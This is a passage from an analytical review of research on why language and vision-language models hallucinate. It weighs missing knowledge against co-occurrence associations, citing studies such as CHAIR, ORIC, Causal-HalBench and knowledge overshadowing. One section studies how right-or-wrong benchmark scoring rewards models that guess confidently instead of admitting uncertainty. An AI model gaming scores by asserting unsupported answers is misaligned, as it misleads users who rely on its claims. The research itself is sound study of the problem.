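Guo and Li's model judges claims, whereas a language model also has to produce them. Kalai and colleagues prove a general link between the two tasks. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting every response to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then:

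error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid responses / E) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E, which adds more than 1/E to its rate of generating errors. The same mistake adds only half of 1/E to its judging error.

Any valid responses that the model wrongly rejects have some total probability in real text. A calibrated model must give about the same total probability to everything it rejects. Valid responses can receive only a little of that, because they are few and each gets at most 1/E, so errors receive the rest. Valid responses also make up half of the test, which gives the factor of 2 again.

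The singleton bound follows from this reduction. A model can judge claims about unseen birthdays no better than chance. If 20% of the test's valid items and 20% of its errors concern unseen birthdays, the model misjudges about 10% of the test and must generate errors about 20% of the time.

The reduction also covers errors by models that are badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. For the prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same prompt with "He", the model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

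This model fails because a word that determines the correct answer does not affect its output, much as "female" had no effect in the question about researchers in deep learning. The reduction covers such errors only by classing them as the result of a poor model. It does not explain why a transformer, which can use every word of its prompt, would fail to use the one that matters.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

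After next-token training, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, and could in principle teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know".

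An experiment compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, the prompt did not mention scoring. In the other, it said that only correct answers earned credit and told the model to guess if unsure.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
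| o4-mini, encouraged to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, encouraged to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt does not mention scoring, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The change in GPT-5-mini between prompts is better evidence about the cause of errors. When encouraged to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points, so on balance roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. The model apparently lacked most of these facts, and whether it made an error depended largely on whether the prompt encouraged guessing.

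A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

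For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% the model gains nothing by answering or declining. A random birthday loses almost 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip, which the 2026 version corrects.)

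The proof that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score is simple and sound. The claim that such scoring causes models to guess also depends on the reasonable assumption that developers select and tune their models to score well.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer did not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models mostly declined more questions as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right. Years of right-or-wrong scoring could have made the models too willing to answer. The same scores would result if the models could not tell many of their errors from facts, which is expected under both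 the override view and Guo and Li's theorem.

### Which wrong answer appears

The bounds on the error rate do not predict which wrong answer a model will give. Kalai and Vempala assume that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for the birthplaces of British musicians if they are especially likely to come from London. Guo and Li also treat all false claims the same, so which ones their ideal model accepts is a matter of chance.

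The argument from scoring implies that a model trained to earn the most points should give the most likely answer given what it knows. Suppose 30% of British musicians come from London and 1% from each of 70 other towns. A calibrated model that knew only "British musician" would answer "London" 30% of the time and be right in about 10% of cases, whereas a model trained to maximise accuracy would answer "London" every time and be right in 30%.

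A model trained for accuracy can therefore repeat the same guess from run to run, just as it would repeat an override. Comparing answers across runs can reveal a guess only where the context does not favour one answer, as with birthdays.

This suggests a way to reconcile the two explanations, in which missing knowledge determines whether an error occurs and association determines what the error contains. For a particular wrong answer w:

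P(model wrongly answers w) = P(fact missing) × P(guess is w, and w is wrong | fact missing)

If the model lacks the birthplaces of 20% of British musicians and always guesses London for those, it will wrongly answer "London" for about 14% of all British musicians, since London is wrong in 70% of the missing cases.

Miao and Kearns' simple models show how both factors can operate together. Each statement lists an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the model picks each item using only the previous one. It may follow a film with its real director, then the genre of another film by that director, then the year of a third film in that genre. Every neighbouring pair occurs in the training data, but the whole statement is false. The singleton rate predicts how often this happens, and co-occurrence determines which items appear in the false statements. Because these models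 can only recombine pairs, they show that the two explanations can be reconciled, but not that this reconciliation holds for large language models.

This view differs from the override view in what should happen when the common association gets stronger. Suppose developers add many more true statements about musicians from London. On either view, the model should guess London more often where it lacks the birthplace. Its other answers should stay right if associations only fill gaps, but some should become wrong if associations override facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing, errors rose with the number of statements of the common fact, which favours the override view. A shortage of memory could produce a similar trend, though, if the added statements took space from rarer facts.

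Guessing is a less plausible explanation for errors on facts that the model demonstrably has, as when it answers each component question correctly but gives a wrong name in response to a long prompt. Partial storage may explain some of these errors, since a weakly stored fact could be lost in noise, but it cannot explain them all. A program that stored only a 3-bit code for a phone number could confirm the number but could hardly ever produce it, so a model that reliably produces the right number unaided must have stored nearly all of it. If the same model then gives a wrong number when the question includes a more famous person's name, it did not lack the fact, and the right answer would have scored higher than the wrong one.

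## Whether captions invent the objects usual for the scene

A captioning model does not have to recall the answer, because the answer is in the picture. If a model writes "sink" under a photograph of a kitchen that has none, it may have registered the bare worktop correctly, but the learned link between kitchens and sinks may have overridden that information. Or it may have registered the worktop too poorly and guessed the most likely object. The caption is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparisons between models, questions or pictures.

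### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure that is still in common use. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) has one version for objects and one for captions:

CHAIR-i = mentioned objects that are absent / all mentioned objects

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

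If ten captions mention 30 objects in total, and three of those objects are absent from the images, CHAIR-i is 10% (3 of 30 objects). If two of the three appear in the same caption, CHAIR-s is 20% (2 of 10 captions). Rohrbach and colleagues counted 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes. They treated an object as present if either the labels or the human-written captions included it.

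Captioning models of the time invented an object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions. Nearly all the models invented dining tables most often, typically after the words "sitting" or "top". The word "kitchen" often came before a false "sink". Most invented objects suited the scene, though a few did not, such as a bed in a bathroom.

Rohrbach and colleagues trained two extra models to help explain why captions included invented objects. One predicted objects from the image alone. The other predicted each word of a caption from the words before it, without seeing the image. An invented object seemed to come from misreading the image if the image-only model also gave it a high probability, and from language habit if the text-only model ranked it near the top. In one example, the caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model predicted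 a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

Rohrbach and colleagues then compared five versions of one captioning system, removing parts of it step by step. The full version invented objects in 10.8% of captions, and a version without the spatial detail of the image did so in 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more also made errors more consistent with the text-only model. During training, one model's errors at first resembled those of the text-only model and later those of the image-only model.

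The result links invented objects to word associations, but it fits the guessing view at least as well as the override view. The versions that made the most errors based on these associations also received the least visual detail, so the associations may have filled in for the missing detail.

Another comparison used a different division of COCO, in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never appeared together in the training captions. Three of the four models invented more objects on this division, and for one of them the share of captions with invented objects rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. The fourth model invented fewer, but its object detector had already been trained on some of the test images. Learned pairings would explain the increase, although the two divisions also differ in their training and test images.

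### The co-occurrence score

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured association directly. They studied vision-language models, which connect an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into numbers) to a general language model. For two objects a and b, their measure is:

association(a, b) = descriptions that mention both / (descriptions that mention a + descriptions that mention b)

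If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 300 mention a plate and 80 mention both, the association between fork and plate is 80/(100 + 300), or 0.2. A caption's *co-occurrence score* is the sum of these values over every pairing of an invented object with another object in the caption.

Captions with invented objects tended to have higher scores. However, the formula adds up associations for invented objects only, so a caption with no invented objects scores zero, no matter how closely its real objects are associated. The score also rises with the number of invented objects. It would be fairer to test whether invented objects are more strongly associated with the rest of the caption than correctly named ones are.

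Zhou and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with two objects, that training on fewer examples in which both appear reduces errors about the second object. This model adds the first object's score to the second's by design, so the proof assumes the first object's influence on the second, which it would need to demonstrate.

Two other findings suggest different causes. Invented objects tend to come late in a description, where earlier mistakes can accumulate, and the models usually give them a lower probability than real objects. The low probability suggests guessing, but co-occurrence statistics could still be overriding the image, because even the most likely next word can have a low probability when many words could follow.

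### Asking about absent objects that suit the scene

A more informative test keeps the picture fixed and changes the question. If association matters, a model should more often claim to see an absent object when that object suits the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) tested models on the absent objects with the highest total PMI with the objects in the picture. Models were less accurate about these than about random absent objects, on which they were very accurate.

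In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. Half were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half were about objects that were expected but absent. To find unexpected objects, they gave GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a photograph and kept the smaller objects that it predicted would not be there. To find expected but absent objects, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They looked up the most similar other photograph and picked the objects missing from the original whose names best fitted the similar one.

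Li and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models. Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 79.6 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 78.6, compared with 88.6 on POPE, an older set of questions of the same type. The most useful comparison replaced the absent objects that suited the scene with random absent ones. From the results, one can work out how often each model wrongly answered "yes":

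| Model | Random absent object | Absent object that suits the scene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 47.0% |

If the rate for random objects reflects errors unrelated to the scene, then the scene accounts for 75% to 88% of the first four models' false "yes" answers about suitable objects. That estimate is probably too high, because CLIP can pick objects that look like something in the picture as well as objects that belong there. In one question that Li and colleagues wrote by hand, the absent object is a sheep and the picture shows a cow, so a model could answer "yes" by mistaking the cow for a sheep.

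The last row of the table supports this doubt. Grounding DINO is an object detector that matches names to regions of an image and writes no captions, yet its error rate rose by the most percentage points. A language habit is unlikely to explain that increase. But a detector can also learn which objects appear together in pictures, so association could still explain it.

Association should also cause the opposite error, making a model overlook an object that doesn't belong in the scene. GPT-5 missed 28% of the unexpected objects and 18% of randomly chosen ones. Many of the unexpected objects were small, but size doesn't fully explain the misses, because GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in POPE and only 84% of the large unexpected ones. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because the unexpected objects were selected partly on the basis of its failure to predict them.

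### Changing the picture

The most direct tests edit the picture itself. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, started with 757 COCO photographs and made 1,387 edited versions, each with one object replaced by another that rarely appears in such company. In one photograph, a person with a backpack is on skis, and in the edited version a bear takes the person's place. Xu and colleagues then asked about three kinds of object:

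- an object that was still there, such as the skis
- the new object, here the bear
- an absent object that often appears with the one they had removed, such as a snowboard

The absent objects matter most here. If a model reports a snowboard partly because it sees a person, it should do so less often once the person has gone. All nine models did make fewer of these errors after the edit, but the size of the effect varied greatly:

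| Model | False "yes" before the edit | False "yes" after the edit | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 41% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 2% |

The median across all nine models is about 13%. These shares probably understate the role of association, because the edit removes only one cue. The snow, the slope and the skis remain, and each also suggests a snowboard.

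The results for the other two questions were in the expected direction but are harder to interpret. Once the person was gone, the models recognised the remaining object less often, by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points. They missed the new object in 6.8% to 29.3% of cases, but a model could also miss a bear because its vision is poor or because the image generator drew the bear badly. Xu and colleagues removed poor edits by hand and used CLIP to check that the new objects were recognisable.

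Xu and colleagues also asked seven of the models for short captions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 54.7% of captions of edited pictures contained an invented object, compared with 44.1% of captions overall. The other six models showed the same pattern. This seems to contradict the yes-or-no results, in which editing reduced false claims. A likely reason is that a caption may call the bear a person, which counts as inventing a person. Association could cause both effects, since a model may infer a person from skis just as it may infer a snowboard from a person. The totals do not separate errors of this kind from other errors.

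Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, tested free description more directly. They covered an object in a photograph until a detector could no longer find it, asked a model for ten detailed descriptions, and kept the picture if at least five mentioned the hidden object. About 800 pictures misled every model used for the selection, typically with pairings such as a sink in a kitchen or a train on a railway. The errors are repeatable, but the collection cannot show how common they are because the pictures were chosen for producing them. A viewer who notices a covered patch above a kitchen worktop might also reasonably infer that it hides a sink. *ReactBench* (2026) describes similar errors after an object is removed, and traces them to a visible counterpart, an activity under way or the scene as a whole.

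### Co-occurrence errors and look-alike errors

In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors caused by association from those caused by visual confusion, using a test called CoSimUE. To test for co-occurrence errors, they had GPT-5 name objects likely to appear with those in a photograph, and an image generator used its suggestions to produce an altered version. To test for similarity errors, they made small random changes to the picture and kept its description the same. Each question had a different right answer for the original and the altered picture, and a model scored only if it got both right.

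| Model | Co-occurrence pairs right | Similarity pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 83.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| Grok 4 | 70.4% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 62.6% |

Of the 16 models, 15 did worse on co-occurrence pairs. But the two sets contain different edits, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the changes were to see. Also, GPT-5 chose the associated objects without using counts from any training data.

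He and colleagues conclude that better image encoders mainly reduce similarity errors. In two versions of the LLaVA model, a higher-resolution encoder raised the similarity score by about 3 percentage points and the co-occurrence score by 1 to 2. If this difference held up, it would suggest that poor vision contributes less to co-occurrence errors than to similarity errors. However, the published percentages imply only about 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs, so each gain amounts to roughly four to six pairs. The difference between the gains is too small to support the conclusion.

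The test also includes 100 questions that no picture could answer, such as the name of a car's owner. Six language models rated how much doubt each answer expressed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 for expressing doubt and GPT-5 scored 39, although GPT-5 did better on both kinds of pair. So a model that often expresses doubt is not necessarily better at avoiding errors when a scene is misleading.

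### Poor vision as the competing cause

*NoLan* (2026) reports evidence that poor image recognition is not the only reason models invent objects. When the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 made errors about whether an object was present, its image encoder alone could usually detect the right answer. At least in that older model, the visual information was often available but did not determine the output.

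In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested vision in newer models. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object, and erased a typical object from a second version of each scene. They asked the models about the unusual object in the full picture, in a crop that included its neighbours, and in a close crop of the object. Most models missed it less often in the crops, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models made poor use of visual detail in the full picture. But cropping also removes the surroundings that make the object seem out of place, so it would correct association errors too.

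The errors that remain in the crops are better evidence of weak vision. Averaged over the two crops, GPT-5.2 missed 12.5% of the objects, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash missed 7.3%. Frontier models of early 2026 therefore still had some trouble with vision itself, at least in generated pictures. Their developers have since released newer models.

DO-Bench provides less evidence about association. It measures "priors" by adding a sentence to the question, such as "I am certain there is no" followed by the object's name. This tests whether a user's claim sways a model's answer, which has little to do with how often objects appear together. When GPT-5.2 answered "yes", it was right 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because three in four questions about an erased object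 came with a sentence correctly stating that it was absent.

Models also make many errors when there is no typical scene to mislead them. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) built a test, Common-O, from new photographs and computer-generated scenes of arbitrarily arranged objects. Models were good at recognising objects in a single picture. But when asked which objects from a list appeared in both of two pictures, the best model, GPT-4o, gave a completely correct answer only 35% of the time. In scenes with 8 to 16 objects, no model exceeded about 1%.

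In Common-O, models named at least one wrong object 53% of the time. Some of these objects may not have been invented, because the scoring also counts an object as wrong if it appears in only one of the two pictures. Ross and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence may play a part, since errors were more frequent when the scene contained similar objects. But similar objects are also easy to confuse, and a model may mix up which picture each one was in. These results show that errors about objects can be very common even when the scene does little to suggest those objects.

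### How the two causes combine

Association and poor vision can both be necessary for the same error. Li and colleagues describe a model as combining the evidence from one region of a picture with what the rest of the scene suggests. When the region provides little evidence, the scene dominates. Bayes' rule shows how this works:

odds that a sink is present = odds from the scene × strength of the visual evidence

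Suppose nine kitchens in ten have a sink, so the odds of a sink are 9 to 1 from the scene alone. A blurred view of the worktop is three times as likely if there is no sink, so the visual evidence multiplies the odds by 1/3. The odds of a sink are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the model is likely to mention one.

If only half of all kitchens had sinks, the same view would give a probability of 25%. If the proportion of kitchens with sinks stayed the same but the view were sharper, so that it was 30 times as likely without a sink as with one, the probability would be about 23%. Removing either cause would prevent the error. The shares of errors due to association and to poor vision can therefore add up to more than 100%, and a high share for one does not imply a low share for the other.

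### How much of the error is association

The best available estimates of the share of false claims caused by association differ widely. Removing one associated object eliminated 2% to 41% of false claims in the Causal-HalBench models, which is probably too low for association as a whole. The comparison with random objects in ORIC gives 75% to 88%, which is probably too high. Both estimates come from yes-or-no questions about objects that researchers chose because they were misleading, so neither measures the share of errors that association causes in ordinary captions.

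Association more clearly influences which object a model invents than whether it invents one. A caption can mention any object, but little would lead a model to mention one that does not suit the scene. Most invented objects in captions are therefore probably usual for the scene. A substantial share of these errors would probably disappear without the association, but the evidence does not establish that most would.

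All the tests so far compare finished models, so they cannot show that co-occurrence in the training images caused the errors. Li and colleagues came closest to a training experiment when they gave Qwen3-VL-8B extra training on 600 questions about unexpected and missing objects. Its false "yes" answers fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, and it also found slightly more of the objects that were present, so it had not merely learned to say "no". But they did not train another copy on 600 ordinary questions for comparison, so any extra training might have helped.

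A decisive experiment would train copies of one captioning model from scratch on sets of pictures that differ only in how often objects appear together. In one set, 90% of kitchens might have a sink, and in another, 50%. The sinks removed from kitchens would go into other scenes, so that both sets had the same number of kitchens and the same number of sinks. Both sets would need the same amount of editing, because otherwise a copy could learn to recognise the traces of an edit. The captions would have to match the edited pictures, and any other training text would need the same balance, since a language model can learn from text alone that kitchens have sinks.

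*Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* (2026) notes that ordinary image collections contain few objects out of place. It replaced objects in COCO photographs to create fitting and unfitting combinations, and the same technique could supply training images for a causal test. Biten and colleagues (2022) had already used data augmentation to weaken the links between objects that usually appear together, but a causal test also needs a matched control copy.

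The researchers would then have each copy describe unedited photographs of kitchens without sinks, in sharp and blurred versions. If co-occurrence in training causes the errors, the copy trained on fewer kitchens with sinks should invent fewer of them. If association only fills in what a picture leaves unclear, the copies should differ on the blurred pictures and agree on the sharp ones. If it overrides clear evidence, the copy trained on the usual kitchens should invent more sinks even in the sharp pictures, where the worktop is clearly empty.

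## Whether wrong facts are the ones usually mentioned with the subject

Some developers publish their language models' training text, so researchers can count how often a wrong answer appears there with the subject of a question and compare that with the count for the right answer.

### Counting companions in the Pile

To make the first measurement of this, Kang and Choi used LAMA, a collection of facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence ("The capital of Canada is") and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. They mainly tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, both trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text.

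The slides for the talk *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of LLMs* (2023) illustrate the co-occurrence count. A program lists the documents that contain each name, then counts the documents that two lists share. If Canada appears in documents 1, 13 and 17 and Toronto in documents 3, 13 and 17, the pair has a count of 2. The count does not depend on how far apart the names are or what the document says about them.

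One version of the test allowed only words that correctly answer some question about the same relation. With that restriction, a rule that always picks the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject gets about 60% of the facts right, about as many as GPT-J. The rule itself uses no information about the relation, but the candidate list supplies much of it. For example, a list of national capitals would exclude Toronto before any documents were counted. Equal scores also don't mean that GPT-J follows the rule, since the two could be right about different facts.

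The errors are more informative. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. Kang and Choi give these examples, with the number of shared documents in brackets:

| Fact asked for | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Country of origin of La Promesse | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
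| Place of Yutaka Abe's death | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Country that contains Were Ilu | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

The counts for Tim Mitchell reappear in Kang and Choi's hypothetical example about Canada. Because many men have that name, some of the 246 documents that mention London may be about somebody else, which is a weakness of the method.

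In the other 62% of failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in no more documents than the right answer did. Most of GPT-J's errors on this test were therefore not association errors, if only co-occurrence with the subject is counted. Some may still reflect an association with another part of the sentence, because "London" often follows "was born in" whoever the subject is.

### The missing baseline

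Kang and Choi also grouped the failures by how large a share of the subject's documents contained the right answer. Their results for GPT-J, rounded and combined, are:

| Share of subject's documents with the right answer (average) | Share with GPT-J's wrong answer (average) | Failures where the wrong answer had the higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
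| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

They conclude that the preference for words that often appear with the subject does the most harm when the fact is rare. The 95% is weak support for this, because almost any way of choosing wrong answers would produce a similar figure. Suppose a relation has 100 candidates, and the right answer ranks 96th by how often it appears with the subject. Then 95 of the 99 wrong candidates have a higher count, and a model that picked among the wrong candidates at random would choose one of these 96% of the time. The 0% at the top of the table follows from arithmetic, because no word can appear in more than all of the subject's documents.

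The rise from 0% to 95% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-J. As the facts became rarer, the average share of the subject's documents that contained its wrong answers fell from 42% to 26%, but the count those answers had to exceed fell much further.

The 26% figure answers part of the objection. When the right answer appears in only 1% of an obscure person's documents, a randomly chosen city would seldom appear in a quarter of them, so GPT-J was apparently not choosing at random. The middle of the table is better evidence than the bottom, though. Where the right answer appeared in 37% of the subject's documents, few other candidates can have appeared in more, yet GPT-J's wrong answer did so in 42% of failures.

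But the 26% average has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so many of the wrong answers must have appeared in far fewer of the subject's documents. A more serious problem is that words like "London", "France" and "Google" appear in many documents on any subject. A model that ignored the subject and named the most common city in its training text would also get a high average. PMI corrects for overall frequency, and Kang and Choi used it to rank candidates in one of their baselines, but they did not use it to analyse GPT-J's errors.

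A fair baseline would compare GPT-J's answer to each failed question with other wrong candidates that are about as common overall. If those candidates appeared with the subject as often as GPT-J's answer did, the model would be biased towards common words, and if they appeared with it less often, towards words that appear with the subject in particular.

Even a clear difference would not rule out guessing, since choosing the candidate that appears most often with the subject is right about 60% of the time with these lists. Kang and Choi also trained the models further on 70% of the facts and then asked about those same facts. All but the smallest model had memorised most of them, but the models still did worse on pairs that were rare in the Pile. Either the old associations still outweighed the new training, or the training was too brief for the models to learn the rare facts.

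*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes an audit of 700 sentences, grouped by how often the people or things they mention occur together in a corpus. The share of accurate sentences rose with every step up in the count, so frequent co-occurrence is, on the whole, a sign of truth. The paper uses such counts to reward models during training, but acknowledges that they can also reward false claims about familiar names.

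### Comparing the top companion with the runner-up

An older study, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022), had a comparison group of the kind that Kang and Choi's analysis lacks. The researchers examined 32 models that fill a gap in a sentence, including several versions of Google's BERT. These models were trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which the researchers could search.

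For each subject, the researchers compared the object that most often appears in the same sentence as the subject with the next most frequent object of the same type. The web browser Safari, for example, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They then estimated how much ranking first raises the chance that the model will give an object as the answer.

The prompts included sentences for which the word usually mentioned with the subject would be wrong. A model still completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". But the effect was far from universal, since "Safari was sold to" was completed with "Boeing" rather than "Apple".

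The study also estimated the effects of two other statistics. One was whether an object was the most frequent companion of the sentence pattern, such as "was born in", regardless of the subject. The other was whether the exact sentence had appeared in the training text. The estimated effects, in percentage points, were:

| What the training text contained | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| The object as the subject's top companion | 18.5 | 19.8 |
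| The object as the pattern's top companion | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| The exact sentence | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The words that often appear with the subject mattered most, but those that often appear with the pattern also had a considerable effect. Some of GPT-J's other errors may therefore have come from the wording of the question.

Elazar and colleagues obtained these figures without retraining any model, so they had to assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the counts and the answers. This is a strong assumption, and they call it untestable. Their adjustment for the size of the counts is also coarse, because it puts all counts above 1,000 in one group. Paris with France (31,535 sentences) and Paris with Germany (3,042) are therefore treated as equally frequent.

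A more basic difficulty is that Paris appears with France so often partly because it is the French capital. A model that had properly learned this fact would also prefer "France" wherever it is correct, so that preference alone doesn't show that the model relies on co-occurrence. Prompts where the word that usually appears with the subject is the wrong answer guard against this problem, but the published effects combine them with prompts where it is the right one.

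Later researchers have increasingly avoided such problems by writing the training text themselves. *Facts in Stats* (2025), one such study, contrasts these controlled experiments with earlier work that traced facts to existing corpora.

### Changing the counts

Researchers who control how often each statement appears can change one count and observe the errors that follow. The two studies of knowledge overshadowing did this with invented facts. In an example from the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, five statements about different events, such as a composer accepting a job and a musician taking up jazz, all have the location "Dubai". A sixth, about a company moving its headquarters, has the location "Istanbul". After training, the researchers ask where the sixth event happened and record how readily the model answers "Dubai".

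The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues used ratios from 10:1 to 100:1 and four tasks, which concerned the date of an event, its location, a person's gender and questions containing "not". They fine-tuned five open models, meaning that they gave finished models extra training. The relative hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
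| Location | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The other models' rates also rose with the ratio. GPT-J's rate on the location task rose from 28.8% to 76.0%. When the training statements were random token sequences, with no meaning a model could already know, its rate rose from 76.6% to 98.3%.

Because only the ratio changed, these experiments show that imbalance in the training data can cause errors. A shortage of memory is unlikely to explain the errors, at least for the larger models, because each natural-language task in the 2025 dataset has only 1,980 short statements, a tiny load for a model with billions of parameters. The result also does not seem limited to fine-tuning. The 2025 study fitted its logarithmic law to models trained from scratch on random sequences, and the law then predicted the error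 rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

The experiments are less informative about whether wrong facts are the ones usually mentioned with the subject. In the Dubai example, no statement pairs Dubai with the company that moved its headquarters. Dubai usually appears with the question "Where was this event location?", so the model is giving the usual answer to that type of question. Elazar and colleagues estimated this effect of the sentence pattern separately. The negation task comes closer to a test of the subject, because "Who is a renowned physicist?" and "Who is not a renowned physicist?" differ by a single word. It also produced the highest rates for Llama-2-7B.

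*When the Wrong Key Wins* used 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. During extra training, the researchers varied how often a shared fact appeared with each person. They then tested whether mentioning that fact moved the model towards the person it had appeared with more often, even though it was true of both.

It did in all three open models. The measure was the shift in the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, averaged over tokens:

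| Model | Smallest imbalance | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

With natural logarithms, 0.564 means that the ratio changes by a factor of about 1.8 per token, while 0.064 means a factor of 1.07. This is the most direct evidence that the counts for a particular subject influence a model's choice. But a shift of that size would not necessarily turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the extra training changed only the last four layers of fully trained models.

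The same researchers asked a model to choose between two scientists in a series of questions, then compared its wrong answers with its right ones. They had the model describe each scientist and counted how often a keyword from the question came up. The average difference in keyword frequency between the two scientists was 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 points for questions it got right, so strong associations were about equally common in both groups.

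Wrong and right answers differed more in how the keywords combined. Two keywords pushed the model towards opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs when the answer was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. A high co-occurrence count is therefore a poor sign of an error unless one also knows which answer the rest of the question supports.

### From Olmo's errors to its training text

Experiments with invented facts leave open whether the errors of an ordinary model follow the counts in its ordinary training data. Sun and colleagues tested this with Olmo-7B and its public corpus, Dolma, using a set of prompts for which a program could identify the false part of the answer. Their method had three steps:

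1. They found the trigger, the group of words that most reliably brought back the same false output when they randomly replaced other words in the prompt.
2. They placed the trigger in new texts, which they completed with random tokens or with words chosen by other language models, and recorded how often the false output returned.
3. They searched Dolma, which has about 400 million documents, for those that contained the trigger, and measured what share of these also contained the false output.

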